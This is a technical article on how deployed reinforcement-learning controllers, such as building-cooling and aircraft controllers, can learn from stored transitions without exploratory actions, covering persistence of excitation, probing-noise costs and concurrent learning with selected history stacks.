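# Learning from stored experience without exploratory actions in deployed reinforcement learning

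## What does it mean for a deployed agent to learn without exploratory actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step, the agent observes the condition of a system, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the immediate result. Its goal is to maximize the total reward over time. The agent is not told beforehand which actions are right, so it has to estimate an action's value from what follows it. Most agents therefore sometimes take exploratory actions, which they choose to gain information even though they currently rate another action higher.

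An exploratory action that only uses computing time in a simulator can break equipment or hurt someone in a working plant, vehicle or online service. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers have therefore asked, mostly separately, whether a deployed agent can keep improving if it always takes the action it currently rates best and learns only from a stored record of what has happened.

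### A cooling controller and its values

A plant that cools a large building is a good running example because learning agents have controlled such plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at a university and a commercial building. Every five minutes, the controller read the state, $s$, which consisted of 50 measurements such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on. It then chose an action, $a$, by setting 12 quantities, including target temperatures and which machines to switch on or off. The reward, $r$, was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so less energy meant more reward. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The fixed engineering rules that ran the plant before were also a policy.

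Learning without exploratory actions would add a condition that Luo and colleagues did not impose, which is that the controller may not try settings only to gather information. It could still move a set point when its estimates favour the move, but it could not run the water two degrees warmer for an afternoon just to see the effect on energy use.

The meter alone is a poor guide for such a controller. Making the cooling towers work harder immediately uses more power, but it gives the chillers colder water, and Luo and colleagues found that in some situations the whole plant then used less. The controller therefore needs an estimate of long-run results. Reinforcement learning has two standard ones, both covered in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of future rewards from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ makes every choice.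 Each reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$, even if $\pi$ would have chosen differently, and $\pi$ makes every choice after that. $Q$ is more useful for control because the controller can compare the available settings and pick the one with the highest value. The policy that always does this is called the greedy policy.

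True values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The value of a setting equals the reward for the next five minutes plus the discounted value of wherever the plant ends up. An estimate of $Q$ usually fails this condition, and the amount by which it fails is the Bellman error. Temporal-difference learning reduces the error one transition at a time, a transition being one recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$. In Q-learning, its best-known form, the update is

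$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The bracket is a one-sample estimate of the Bellman error for the greedy policy, and $\alpha$ is a step size. In an invented example, the controller's rating for the present setting is −380, the plant uses 40 units of energy, and the best action in the next state has a rating of −350. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the sample gives the present setting a value of −40 − 315 = −355. The bracket is then 25. Because the setting did slightly better than its rating, the rating rises from −380 to −377.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

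The maximum in that rule is the value of the best next action, whether or not the plant took it. A transition produced by an old policy can therefore still help to estimate the value of a new one, which makes Q-learning an off-policy method. On-policy methods estimate the value of the policy that is acting now and need data from that policy. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, gives the example of an agent that used to choose a good action in some state and now chooses a bad one. The value $V$ of the state has dropped, because $V$ depends on what the agent will do there, but the $Q$ values of the two actions have not changed. Old records of either action can distort an estimate of $V$ for the current policy, but they can safely be used to update a table of $Q$ values.

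Most of the difficulty arises because the rule updates only the estimate for the action the plant took. After a year at one water temperature, the controller may have an excellent estimate for that temperature but only a guess for the next one up.

### The usual ways to explore, and their price

The crudest remedy is $\epsilon$-greedy, which takes a random action with some small probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. The random action can be any available action, including a harmful one. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that random exploration may constantly crash the helicopter in a helicopter-hovering task, and that an agent with no prior knowledge has to visit a harmful state before it can label the state as harmful. In a data centre the equivalent harms are overheated devices and interrupted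 services, and *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) places the greatest risk in the early stage of exploration, when the agent also has the least information.

Control engineers more often use probing noise, a small disturbance added to the input the controller would have applied anyway. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues let noise alone set the controls of a data centre's server floor for three hours. Every 30 seconds, each fan speed and valve opening moved by a random amount within a range that past operation suggested was safe. They also capped the size of each move, because large changes may wear out the hardware. This noise is gentler than a random draw from all possible actions, but it still uses energy and wears the hardware to try settings that nobody thinks are best. Reducing the noise also limits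 what the agent can learn. García and Fernández, who add noise to a safe baseline policy, observe that with no noise the agent runs no risk but discovers nothing new. Some of the theory in adaptive control requires the disturbance to continue forever, a condition called persistence of excitation, so the extra energy use and wear would continue too.

A third approach is optimism. The agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total, so it tends to favour rarely used actions until it has tried them often enough. In the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, the bonus depends on how many times the agent has already chosen the action in that state. The controller of Luo and colleagues used a set of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their forecasts differed. It counted this spread against a setting on ordinary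 steps and in the setting's favour on exploratory steps. Optimism wastes fewer trials than choosing at random, but it steers the plant towards the settings with the least data, and in a well-run plant some of those are rare because the engineers avoided them. Optimism can also be hard to compute. For linear systems with unknown dynamics, Lazic and colleagues call the search for the most favourable model that fits the data intractable.

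### Four settings that look alike

Phrases such as "learning from stored data" and "safe learning" cover several arrangements, and a result for one seldom carries over to another.

In offline reinforcement learning, engineers export a log, train a policy on it and install the policy. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the air-cooling units of a production data centre from its historical logs. They report that it saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments without breaching the safety limits. In the pure form of this setting, the dataset is fixed, so the results of the new policy's actions are never added to it and cannot correct a mistaken estimate.

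A deployed agent that learns without exploratory actions acts greedily, records every transition, and keeps updating its estimates from the growing history. If it overestimates a setting, it will choose that setting and record the disappointing result, which helps correct the mistake. But it never chooses a setting that looks worse than it is, so it may never collect the evidence needed to correct that estimate.

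Lazic and colleagues ran something close to this on their server floor, although their controller learned a model of how temperatures and pressures respond and not a value function. They fitted the same kind of linear model to three bodies of data:

- three hours of deliberate random exploration;
- a week of logs from the existing controllers;
- three hours in which the agent always applied whatever its latest model rated as optimal, which in their words "contains no exploratory actions".

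Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. The average cost of fan power and water, over the times and cooling units where temperature and pressure were close to target, was 110 with the exploratory data, 118 with the old logs and 140 with the greedy data. Conditions differed between the days, and the greedy model had somewhat warmer inlet water, but its cost was also the highest in each of the four bands of water temperature and server load compared. It held the targets about as well as the exploratory model did. This would fit a known weakness of such controllers, which can settle on a wrong model and stay with it. One day per model on one floor is thin evidence against greedy learning in general, and three hours is a very short history. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that exploration is unnecessary.

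An agent that explores within safe limits still takes actions to gain information, though from a restricted set. This is often mistaken for learning without exploration because the agent avoids danger. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) first learns a model of the system from stored data, then uses it to build a barrier function, a function of the state that defines a safe set. While the agent explores, a correction step alters any proposed action that the model predicts would lead out of the set. Similarly, the controller of Luo and colleagues discarded settings that it predicted would break a constraint and explored among the rest.

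Finally, an agent may stop learning when it is deployed. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling built on a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, describes a cautious, staged deployment. Operators train the agent in the simulator and check it on a small physical testbed. They then run it in "shadow mode", where it computes decisions from live sensor data and operators log them without carrying them out. Next, they let it control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. An agent whose policy stays frozen from then on takes no exploratory actions, but it does not learn either, so its policy does not change when scale builds up in a heat exchanger or a technician recalibrates a sensor.

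### Where the information can come from

One source of information for an agent that takes no exploratory actions is the variation already in its logs. Earlier controllers, manual overrides and old commissioning tests may all have left transitions at settings that the present policy would not choose. The amount of variation depends on who or what was in control. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from the old rule-based controller, which was fully deterministic and never changed many of its actions. A network could predict energy use well from those data without using the actions, and its forecasts often didn't change when the engineers varied the action inputs. They eventually trained only on data from their own exploring controller, although the old log was about ten times larger. The experiment was too short to measure how much that helped. Lazic and colleagues had the same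 problem with their week of logs, which held 56 times more data than their three hours of exploration. The old controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could fit the offset and miss the effect of the fans and valves.

Ordinary operation produces variation without exploratory actions. The weather changes, the load rises and falls with the day and the week, machines age, and the greedy policy shifts as its estimates do. But weather changes the state, and a greedy controller with settled estimates always takes the same action in a given state. If it always picks the same setting on hot days, the agent cannot separate the effect of the heat from the effect of the setting using this data without a further assumption about how the two combine.

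The agent's remaining way to learn about an untried setting is to predict its effect with a model. *Building HVAC Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning via Neural Network Based Model Approximation* (2019) argues for a model because real systems forbid certain actions, so the agent needs to predict their outcomes without taking them. A model fitted only to a narrow log has the same gaps as the log, but knowledge from outside the log can be built into it. Zhan and colleagues had historical data that covered only a narrow range, so they built the layout of the server room and the time-reversal symmetry of physical laws into their model.

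### What experience replay was for

Experience replay, the standard way to reuse stored experience, dates from the early 1990s. Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, proposed it as one of three ways to speed up learning, alongside learned models and instruction from a teacher. The longer 1992 paper tested all three in a simulated world where an agent had to find food and survive among obstacles and moving enemies. The basic algorithms of the time used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are better not repeated. His agents stored their transitions and fed them to the learning rule repeatedly, so credit for a good outcome spread back to earlier actions with fewer real steps.

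Replay let Lin's agents learn more from each trial. Part of his motive was to avoid harm, since he reasoned that a faster learner suffers less damage in a hostile environment. But his agents never stopped exploring. A random selector chose their actions, favouring the highly rated ones, because he held that an agent must sometimes take actions that appear suboptimal in order to judge them.

Lin also warned that replay helps only while the environment's laws stay the same or change slowly. Replay can also mislead. If an action brings a heavy penalty four times in five, and the agent repeatedly replays the one time it didn't, the agent will come to rate the action harmless. Replaying old actions is safe when $Q$ values are stored in a table, but when a neural network adjusts one estimate, it disturbs others. Lin's agents therefore skipped stored actions that the current policy would rarely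 choose. The learner that relied on $V$ did best when it skipped actions with less than a 20 per cent chance under the current policy. The Q-learner did about equally well with cut-offs of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, and badly without a cut-off.

Later algorithms kept replay and exploration together. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) analyses one that begins with a period of exploration to put the first transitions into memory. Each later iteration either replays a stored transition or takes a real step, which may be greedy or exploratory. The exploratory steps are easy to delete, and the program will still run. The questions are whether it still learns the right values, what its record must contain for that to happen, and which guarantees still hold in deployment, with noisy sensors, limited memory, ageing machines and hard safety limits. The cooling literature offers less on the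 last question than its volume suggests. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

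## Why do learning rules normally need exploration?

When a designer deletes the exploratory steps, the agent loses information that it cannot recover by running for longer. A system whose state is a single number is enough to show which information this is. Let $x$ be the gap between a temperature and its target, and let $u$ be the control input:

$$x'=1.2x+u,\qquad \text{cost}=x^2+u^2$$

Without control, the gap grows by 20 per cent at every step. There is no noise or discounting. The agent minimizes cost, so the greedy action is the one with the lowest $Q$. It does not know the growth factor, 1.2, or how strongly $u$ affects the gap. It has one controller, $u=-0.7x$, which halves the gap at each step, and it records what happens.

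### One controller gives one equation

Control engineers call problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost linear-quadratic regulation. Bradtke, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, an early convergence result for this kind of problem, uses the fact that $Q$ is then a weighted sum of products of states and actions. In the example it has three weights:

$$Q(x,u)=\theta_1x^2+\theta_2xu+\theta_3u^2$$

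The Bellman equation requires $Q$ at one step, minus $Q$ at the next step, to equal the cost in between. Under this controller the features $(x^2,xu,u^2)$ are $x^2(1,-0.7,0.49)$. One step later the gap has halved, so they are a quarter of that. Each transition therefore gives

$$0.75x^2\,(\theta_1-0.7\,\theta_2+0.49\,\theta_3)=1.49x^2$$

The regressor is the vector that multiplies the unknown weights, here $0.75x^2(1,-0.7,0.49)$. If the gap starts at 10, the first transition makes 75 times the bracket equal to 149. The second makes 18.75 times the bracket equal to 37.25, which is the same equation divided by four. More transitions, or replays of the first one, would only repeat this equation.

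The equation gives the bracket as $1.49/0.75=1.987$, so $Q(x,-0.7x)=1.987x^2$, which is the cost of carrying on as now. But one equation can't determine three weights, so the cost of any other action remains unknown. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that several different plants (systems under control) produce the same behaviour under a fixed linear feedback. In the example, every plant $x'=ax+bu$ with $a-0.7b=0.5$ would have produced the same log. Here are four of these plants, with the weights each implies and the action an agent would take if it believed those weights.

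| Plant that fits the log | Weights on $x^2$, $xu$, $u^2$ | Greedy action | Next state on the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2x+u$ (the real one) | 3.861, 4.768, 2.987 | $-0.798x$ | $0.402x$ |
| $0.5x$ (the input does nothing) | 1.497, 0, 1 | $0$ | $1.2x$ |
| $-0.2x-u$ (the input works backwards) | 1.079, 0.795, 2.987 | $-0.133x$ | $1.067x$ |
| $0.993x+0.705u$ | 2.960, 2.781, 1.987 | $-0.7x$ | $0.5x$ |

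All four sets of weights have zero Bellman error on every recorded transition. An agent with the second set would predict that the gap closes by itself and switch the control off to save effort. The gap would then grow, and the new data would show that the prediction was wrong. An agent with the weights in the last row would rate its present controller as the best one available, so it would never change anything. A greedy learner can therefore get stuck even when its estimates agree perfectly with the log.

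### Evaluating a policy and improving it

An agent can therefore evaluate a policy without exploratory actions, but to improve the policy it needs to know about actions the policy doesn't take. In the example, the best action is $-\frac{\theta_2}{2\theta_3}x$, which depends only on the two weights that involve $u$. The agent can't determine either weight from the log.

The same gap occurs in larger systems. Bradtke tested his method on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables and one control input, for which $Q$ has 231 weights. If the input is always a fixed linear function of the state, the features can vary in at most 210 independent directions, even if the beam passes through every possible state. The log is then 21 equations short. The formula for a better controller uses the 21 weights that involve the input. Bradtke added normally distributed noise to the input and revised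 the controller every 500 steps. After eight revisions, only the computer's precision limited further improvement.

Evaluation also requires the beam's state to keep moving in varied ways to cover those 210 directions, which doesn't happen when the beam is at rest. The scalar example needs only one nonzero state, which makes evaluation look easier than it usually is.

Q-learning is off-policy but has the same problem, because each transition still gives only one equation in three unknowns, though a more complicated one. Bradtke also tried Q-learning with exploration noise on linear-quadratic problems and found that, on a scalar plant, it could converge to either of two solutions, depending on the initial estimates. One of these solutions gave a controller that destabilized the plant.

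Knowledge from outside the log does help. If an engineer already knows that one unit of $u$ moves the state by one unit, a single transition is enough to find the 1.2, and the missing weights can then be calculated. Kamalapurkar, Walters and Dixon make a similar assumption in *Model-based reinforcement learning for approximate optimal regulation*, where the method has to learn how the system drifts by itself but is given the effect of the input. The need for exploration therefore depends partly on what the designer treats as unknown. Without such knowledge, the missing equations have to come from transitions in which the action departed from the rule, whether an exploring agent or an older controller produced them.

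### Persistence of excitation

Adaptive control, the branch of control engineering in which a controller adjusts itself while it runs, has a standard way to express "enough variation". Write $\varphi(t)$ for the regressor at time $t$. It is persistently exciting if there are a window length $T>0$ and a level $\alpha>0$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

$$\int_t^{t+T}\varphi(\tau)\,\varphi(\tau)^{\top}\,d\tau\;\succeq\;\alpha I$$

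where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for any vector $v$ of length one, the integral of $(v^{\top}\varphi)^2$ over the window is at least $\alpha$. No direction may go quiet for longer than $T$, ever. In discrete time a sum replaces the integral.

The scalar example fails the test for every window. If $v$ is proportional to $(0.7,1,0)$, its product with $(1,-0.7,0.49)$ is zero, so the log contains no information about that combination of weights.

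Persistence of excitation must hold for every starting time because of how simple learning rules work. A gradient rule corrects its estimate only along the current regressor, then discards the record. Error in any other direction remains until a later regressor points that way. Persistence of excitation guarantees that each time window removes at least a fixed fraction of the error, whatever its direction, so the estimates converge exponentially. A learner that keeps its records can converge under weaker conditions.

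Many adaptive controllers work without meeting the condition. As Kamalapurkar and colleagues point out, they can usually hold a system at its target even if their parameter estimates never become correct. A learner that seeks the optimal controller needs more accurate estimates, because it derives the controller from the estimated values. If the weights are wrong, the controller is generally not optimal, even when it keeps the system stable.

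Engineers can design an input that excites a linear plant. Kaheni, Persson and colleagues quote the standard result in *A Modified Adaptive Data-Enabled Policy Optimization Control to Resolve State Perturbations*. Suppose a plant with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs is controllable, meaning that the inputs can steer it to any state. If the input sequence is varied enough (technically, persistently exciting of order $n+1$), the recorded states and inputs together span all $n+m$ dimensions, which is enough to identify the plant from noise-free data. The designer can check that the input sequence is varied enough before sending it.

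For nonlinear systems, Kamalapurkar and colleagues state that no analytical method exists for computing a suitable exploration signal. The regressor depends on the system's path, which depends on the controller, which depends on estimates the agent has not made yet. Designers instead add a signal that looks rich enough and check whether the estimates converge. Even in the linear case, Bradtke could not say which signals would satisfy his theorem. The normally distributed noise he used did not meet the theorem's condition, though it worked very well in the experiment.

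An operator also cannot confirm the condition while the system runs, because it concerns all future windows and the log contains only past ones. Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha note that someone would have to validate the condition in advance. Their learning controller for systems with limited actuators uses stored data to relax it.

A regressor can also satisfy the definition and still be of little use. The definition requires only that $\alpha$ be positive, but if $\alpha$ is tiny, small measurement errors cause large errors in the weights. Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report that this happens in practice. They cite an earlier numerical comparison of continuous-time methods and say that good excitation was hard to achieve even on low-order systems, that adding a few terms to the value function worsened the conditioning of the equations by orders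 of magnitude, and that the weights sometimes diverged.

### Why good control removes the information

A controller that does its job well makes the condition harder to meet, for two separate reasons.

It brings the system to rest. In the example, the gap halves at each step, so the regressor, which is proportional to $x^2$, shrinks to a quarter of its previous size. After ten steps it is about a millionth of its initial size. By then the slightest sensor noise would hide even the one equation that the log can supply.

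A feedback controller also cancels disturbances, including the probing noise a designer adds to the input. Wallace and Si measured how much of this noise survives in a model of a hypersonic vehicle cruising at Mach 15. In the loop that controls the angle of the flight path, the smallest reduction in the noise's effect was about twentyfold, for oscillations near one radian per second. Below about 0.1 and above about 2.5 radians per second, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. This is good for flight control, but it means the noise has to be very large before the vehicle responds visibly. Wallace and Si call this "a fundamental conflict between classical/RL control principles" and conclude that the control surfaces probably could not deliver enough noise within reasonable limits.

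The figures come from a linear approximation of one simulated vehicle, and a slower or looser controller would suppress less of the probing. But whatever the vehicle, the more strongly feedback counteracts unwanted inputs, the more probing it takes to produce the same movement.

Wallace and Si propose varying the target as well as the input. A good controller resists disturbances but follows its commands, so slow changes in the commanded flight angle reach the vehicle almost undiminished. This makes excitation much easier, and it works with most existing algorithms without changes to their theory. It still requires exploration, however, because someone has to command flight angles that the mission does not call for to see what happens. Where normal work already includes such changes of target, it may provide the information without extra commands.

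### What current methods pay for probing

Recent data-driven methods for linear-quadratic control use data far more efficiently than the algorithms of the early 1990s, but they still add probing. *Stability-Certified On-Policy Data-Driven LQR via Recursive Learning and Policy Gradient* (Sforni, Carnevale and colleagues, 2025) presents Relearn LQR, which learns while it controls. At each step, it applies the current controller plus a small oscillating signal, called the dither, and records the result. It then updates a least-squares estimate of the plant, giving older records less weight, and moves the controller a small step down the estimated gradient of the cost.

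Sforni and colleagues prove that, from a suitable starting point and with small enough steps, the controller converges to the optimum and the plant estimate converges to the true plant. However, the state keeps oscillating about the target, with an amplitude that the dither determines. In their simulation of a manoeuvrable aircraft, the speed, angle of attack, pitch rate and pitch angle all kept oscillating after the learning had finished.

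According to the theorem, the designer can make the swing as small as desired. But the analysis assumes a plant with no disturbances, where even a faint dither gives exact estimates. On a noisy plant, a fainter dither gives less accurate estimates. The permanent dither does let the agent detect changes in the plant. When Sforni and colleagues let the aircraft's dynamics drift during a run, the errors rose and then fell again without a restart.

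Data-enabled policy optimization (DeePO) works from stored data more directly. Zhao, Dörfler and You (2023) introduced it in *Data-enabled Policy Optimization for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, and their original version needs only a finite batch of sufficiently exciting data. The adaptive version adds each new measurement to the store and improves the controller at every step. Kaheni and colleagues explain that it still needs probing noise because, once the state approaches zero and the controller stops changing, the data can lose the full rank that the method relies on. DeePO averages over all its records, so a long stretch of near-zero states dilutes the informative ones.

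They say this noise causes oscillation, wears out actuators, uses more energy and worsens control. They had reason to stress these drawbacks because they were proposing a replacement, and their evidence is a short simulation of one four-state plant rather than measurements from a worn machine. Still, adding noise to a system at rest does make it oscillate.

Bhole and colleagues put a figure on the cost. For a linear plant with random disturbances, probing noise with covariance $\Psi$ adds

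$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_K\Psi)$$

to the average cost of every step, where $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the diagonal of a matrix and $S_K$ measures how steeply the long-run cost rises as the input moves away from its best value. In the scalar example $S_K$ is 2.987, the weight on $u^2$, so noise of variance $\sigma^2$ costs $2.987\sigma^2$ per step. Now let random disturbances of variance $w$ act on that plant. The controller $-0.7x$ costs $1.987w$ per step and the best possible controller costs $1.952w$. Perfect learning would therefore save less than 2 per cent. If the noise never stopped, it would use up the whole saving as soon as its standard deviation exceeded about 11 per cent of that of the disturbances. A worse starting controller would leave more to gain, and a designer who was sure that the plant would never change could turn the noise off after learning.

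According to Bhole and colleagues, both DeePO and the related policy-gradient adaptive control methods leave the amount and shape of the noise to the designer. Their own method includes the performance lost to probing in the objective, and puts more noise where it degrades performance less. In their simulations, with the performance lost to probing held equal, this shape reduced the loss from imperfect controllers on nearly all the plants they tried. The method still keeps a minimum level of noise as long as its penalty weight is above zero. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) compares random noise with smooth sine waves and finds that learning is slightly slower with sine waves in a clean simulation. Sine waves may suit real machines better, because their unmodelled behaviour tends to appear at high frequencies, which random noise excites.

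Kaheni and colleagues instead propose a version of DeePO that adds no noise once the system is at rest. When the state is close to zero, the algorithm applies the controller's output unchanged, stores no data and doesn't update the controller. If a disturbance pushes the state away from zero while the controller has stopped changing, the algorithm multiplies the controller's output by a random factor, chosen from a range that keeps the system stable, and records the response. These random factors are still exploratory actions, but the algorithm applies them only while the system is already moving, so the system can settle between disturbances.

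## How can stored transitions take the place of probing noise?

If a learner stored its measurements instead of discarding each one after use, the plant would have to move in each direction only once. Chowdhary and Johnson (2010) proved in *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* that an adaptive controller that learns from recorded and current data together drives its tracking and parameter errors to zero exponentially, provided that the recorded data contain enough linearly independent entries. An operator can check this rank condition at any time because it depends only on data already in memory.

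Chowdhary's doctoral thesis (2010) reports that traditional adaptive controllers, which don't use recorded data, often improve little even when the system follows the same command repeatedly, because their parameters never reach the right values. The method that uses recorded and current data together is called concurrent learning.

### The update and its error equation

Let $\theta$ be the vector of $m$ unknown parameters, and let every measurement satisfy $y=\varphi^{\top}\theta$, where $\varphi$ is the regressor. In the scalar example, $\theta$ holds the three weights of $Q$ and $y$ is the cost of one step. The history stack holds $p$ past pairs $(\varphi_j,y_j)$, and the estimate $\hat\theta$ changes at the rate

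$$\dot{\hat\theta}=-\gamma\,\varphi(t)\,e(t)-\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{p}\varphi_j\,e_j(t),\qquad e_j(t)=\varphi_j^{\top}\hat\theta(t)-y_j$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. The first term is the ordinary gradient rule, in which $e(t)$ is the error on the current measurement. The sum applies the same correction to every stored pair. The learner recomputes each stored pair's error $e_j$ with its latest estimate, so a pair that the estimate already fits has no effect, while one that it doesn't fit keeps contributing a correction, even if the plant has been at rest for an hour.

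Write $\tilde\theta=\hat\theta-\theta$ for the parameter error. Each $e_j$ then equals $\varphi_j^{\top}\tilde\theta$, so the update becomes

$$\dot{\tilde\theta}=-\gamma\left(\varphi(t)\varphi(t)^{\top}+\Omega\right)\tilde\theta,\qquad \Omega=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\varphi_j\varphi_j^{\top}$$

The convergence proof takes one more line. The squared length of the error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\tilde\theta\|^2=-2\gamma\left[(\varphi^{\top}\tilde\theta)^2+\tilde\theta^{\top}\Omega\,\tilde\theta\right]\le-2\gamma\,\lambda_{\min}(\Omega)\,\|\tilde\theta\|^2$$

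where $\lambda_{\min}(\Omega)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Omega$. The term from the current measurement can only help, so the bound ignores it. The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma\lambda_{\min}(\Omega)t}$. The smallest eigenvalue is above zero exactly when the stored regressors span all $m$ dimensions, and its size sets the guaranteed rate. Persistence of excitation requires the plant to produce a matrix like $\Omega$ afresh in every time window. With a stack, the plant has to produce it once, which is finite excitation.

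The original application also involves a tracking error, which is the gap between an aircraft's response and that of a reference model it should follow. In *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning* (2011), Chowdhary and Johnson use unknown parameters to describe the forces that the aircraft's design model left out. The current-data term uses the tracking error. The convergence proof adds a weighted square of the tracking error to the square of the parameter error. In the derivative of this sum, the terms that mix the two errors cancel, and the remaining terms make both errors shrink.

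The exponential guarantee applies when the designer knows the functions that make up $\varphi$ but not their weights. If a neural network has to approximate unknown functions, Chowdhary and Johnson guarantee only that the errors stay within a bounded neighbourhood of zero.

In continuous time, the learner also needs the rate at which the state was changing at each recorded point, and sensors seldom measure this directly. Chowdhary and Johnson estimate the rate by smoothing. Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015) avoid needing the rate by integrating the equations over a short interval, which also made the method more robust to noise in their simulations. Using estimated rates can weaken the convergence guarantee. Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017), in *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*, prove that errors vanish under persistent excitation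 but only stay within a bound under finite excitation. This problem does not arise in discrete time, because each transition includes the next state.

### The scalar example with a varied history

The plant $x'=1.2x+u$, with cost $x^2+u^2$, left its learner stuck because every transition under $u=-0.7x$ gave the same equation. Now suppose the log also contains one step at $u=-0.5x$ and one at $u=-0.9x$, left by controllers that ran the plant in earlier years. The agent still wants to know the value of its present controller, $-0.7x$. For a gap of 1 at the start of each step, the three records are:

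| Recorded action | Next gap | Regressor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | (0.510, −0.157, 0.010) | 1.25 |
| −0.7 | 0.5 | (0.750, −0.525, 0.368) | 1.49 |
| −0.9 | 0.3 | (0.910, −0.837, 0.766) | 1.81 |

Each regressor is again the features of the recorded step minus those of the next step. The agent computes the next step's features using the action the current controller would take, −0.7 times the next gap, regardless of what the old controller did.

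The three regressors are independent, since their matrix has a determinant of magnitude 0.012. Solving the three equations gives the weights (3.861, 4.768, 2.987), the same as the real plant's. The agent can now predict what happens if it departs from its own rule, and the improved controller is $u=-\frac{4.768}{2\times2.987}x=-0.798x$. The best possible gain is 0.794.

The agent can reuse the same records for the next revision. For any controller $u=-kx$, the absolute value of the determinant is $0.016\,[1-(1.2-k)^2]$, which is positive for every $k$ that stabilizes the plant. The agent can therefore replace $-0.7x$ with $-0.798x$, recompute the regressors and solve again. This gives a gain of 0.794 to three decimals, so the agent has moved from a mediocre controller to an almost optimal one without trying any new actions.

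This calculation depends on how much the old controllers differed. If the recorded ratios of action to state are −0.69, −0.70 and −0.71, the determinant falls from 0.012 to 0.0000015. The rank condition still holds, and with perfect data the agent would recover the same weights. But suppose the meter reads the middle record's cost as 1.491 instead of 1.490. With the widely spaced records, this error changes the improved gain from 0.798 to 0.799. With the closely spaced ones, it changes the estimated weight on $u^2$ to about −7, which would imply that increasing the input can lower the total cost without limit.

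Closely spaced records also slow the replay rule. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Omega$ is about $3.7\times10^{-4}$ for the first stack and $2.1\times10^{-9}$ for the second. A discrete version of the update with a step size of 0.5 would need about 3,700 passes through the first stack to halve the slowest-decaying part of the error, and roughly 670 million through the second. Solving the equations directly would avoid these repeated passes but would not reduce the sensitivity to noise.

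### Choosing which records to keep

Memory and computing time limit the size of the stack, so the learner has to choose which records to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the most recent ones, but this works poorly for a plant that settles. In the scalar example, the stack would soon hold only values near zero. In *Off-Policy Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based Constrained Robust Optimal Control*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) criticize earlier replay methods for using the informative data from the initial phase only briefly and then discarding them.

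Chowdhary and Johnson choose by the quantity that sets the convergence rate. Put the stored regressors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$. Then $\Omega=ZZ^{\top}$, and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Omega$ is the square of the smallest singular value of $Z$. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. While the stack has room, add a new point if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set threshold.
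2. When the stack is full, put the new point in the place of each stored point in turn, and compute the smallest singular value each time.
3. Make the best of these swaps if it raises the smallest singular value above its present level. Otherwise, discard the new point.

Suppose the stack holds the ratios −0.69, −0.70 and −0.71, and a record at −0.9 arrives. The algorithm would replace the record at −0.70, because its two neighbours carry almost the same information. The determinant would rise about 400-fold. A rule that drops the oldest record could remove any of the three.

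Once the stack is full, the smallest singular value can't fall, which also helps prove stability. Each swap changes the error equation, and a system that switches between stable equations can be unstable. *Lyapunov-based integration of a data recording algorithm in adaptive control* therefore includes the selection rule in the stability analysis.

Chowdhary and Johnson compared selection rules on a 40-second simulation of wing rock, a rolling oscillation that can grow until it damages an agile aircraft. The controller had to learn six weights. Without stored data, the weights stopped changing at the wrong values when the aircraft came to rest. With a stack that never replaced a point, they kept moving towards the true values after the aircraft had settled, but were still some way off at the end. The stack's smallest singular value finished at 0.0265. It was 0.0980 when new points replaced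 the oldest ones, and 0.3519 with the selection algorithm, which brought the weights to their true values within 20 seconds. The comparison covers only one simulated manoeuvre with one learning rate, but the ranking matches the theory.

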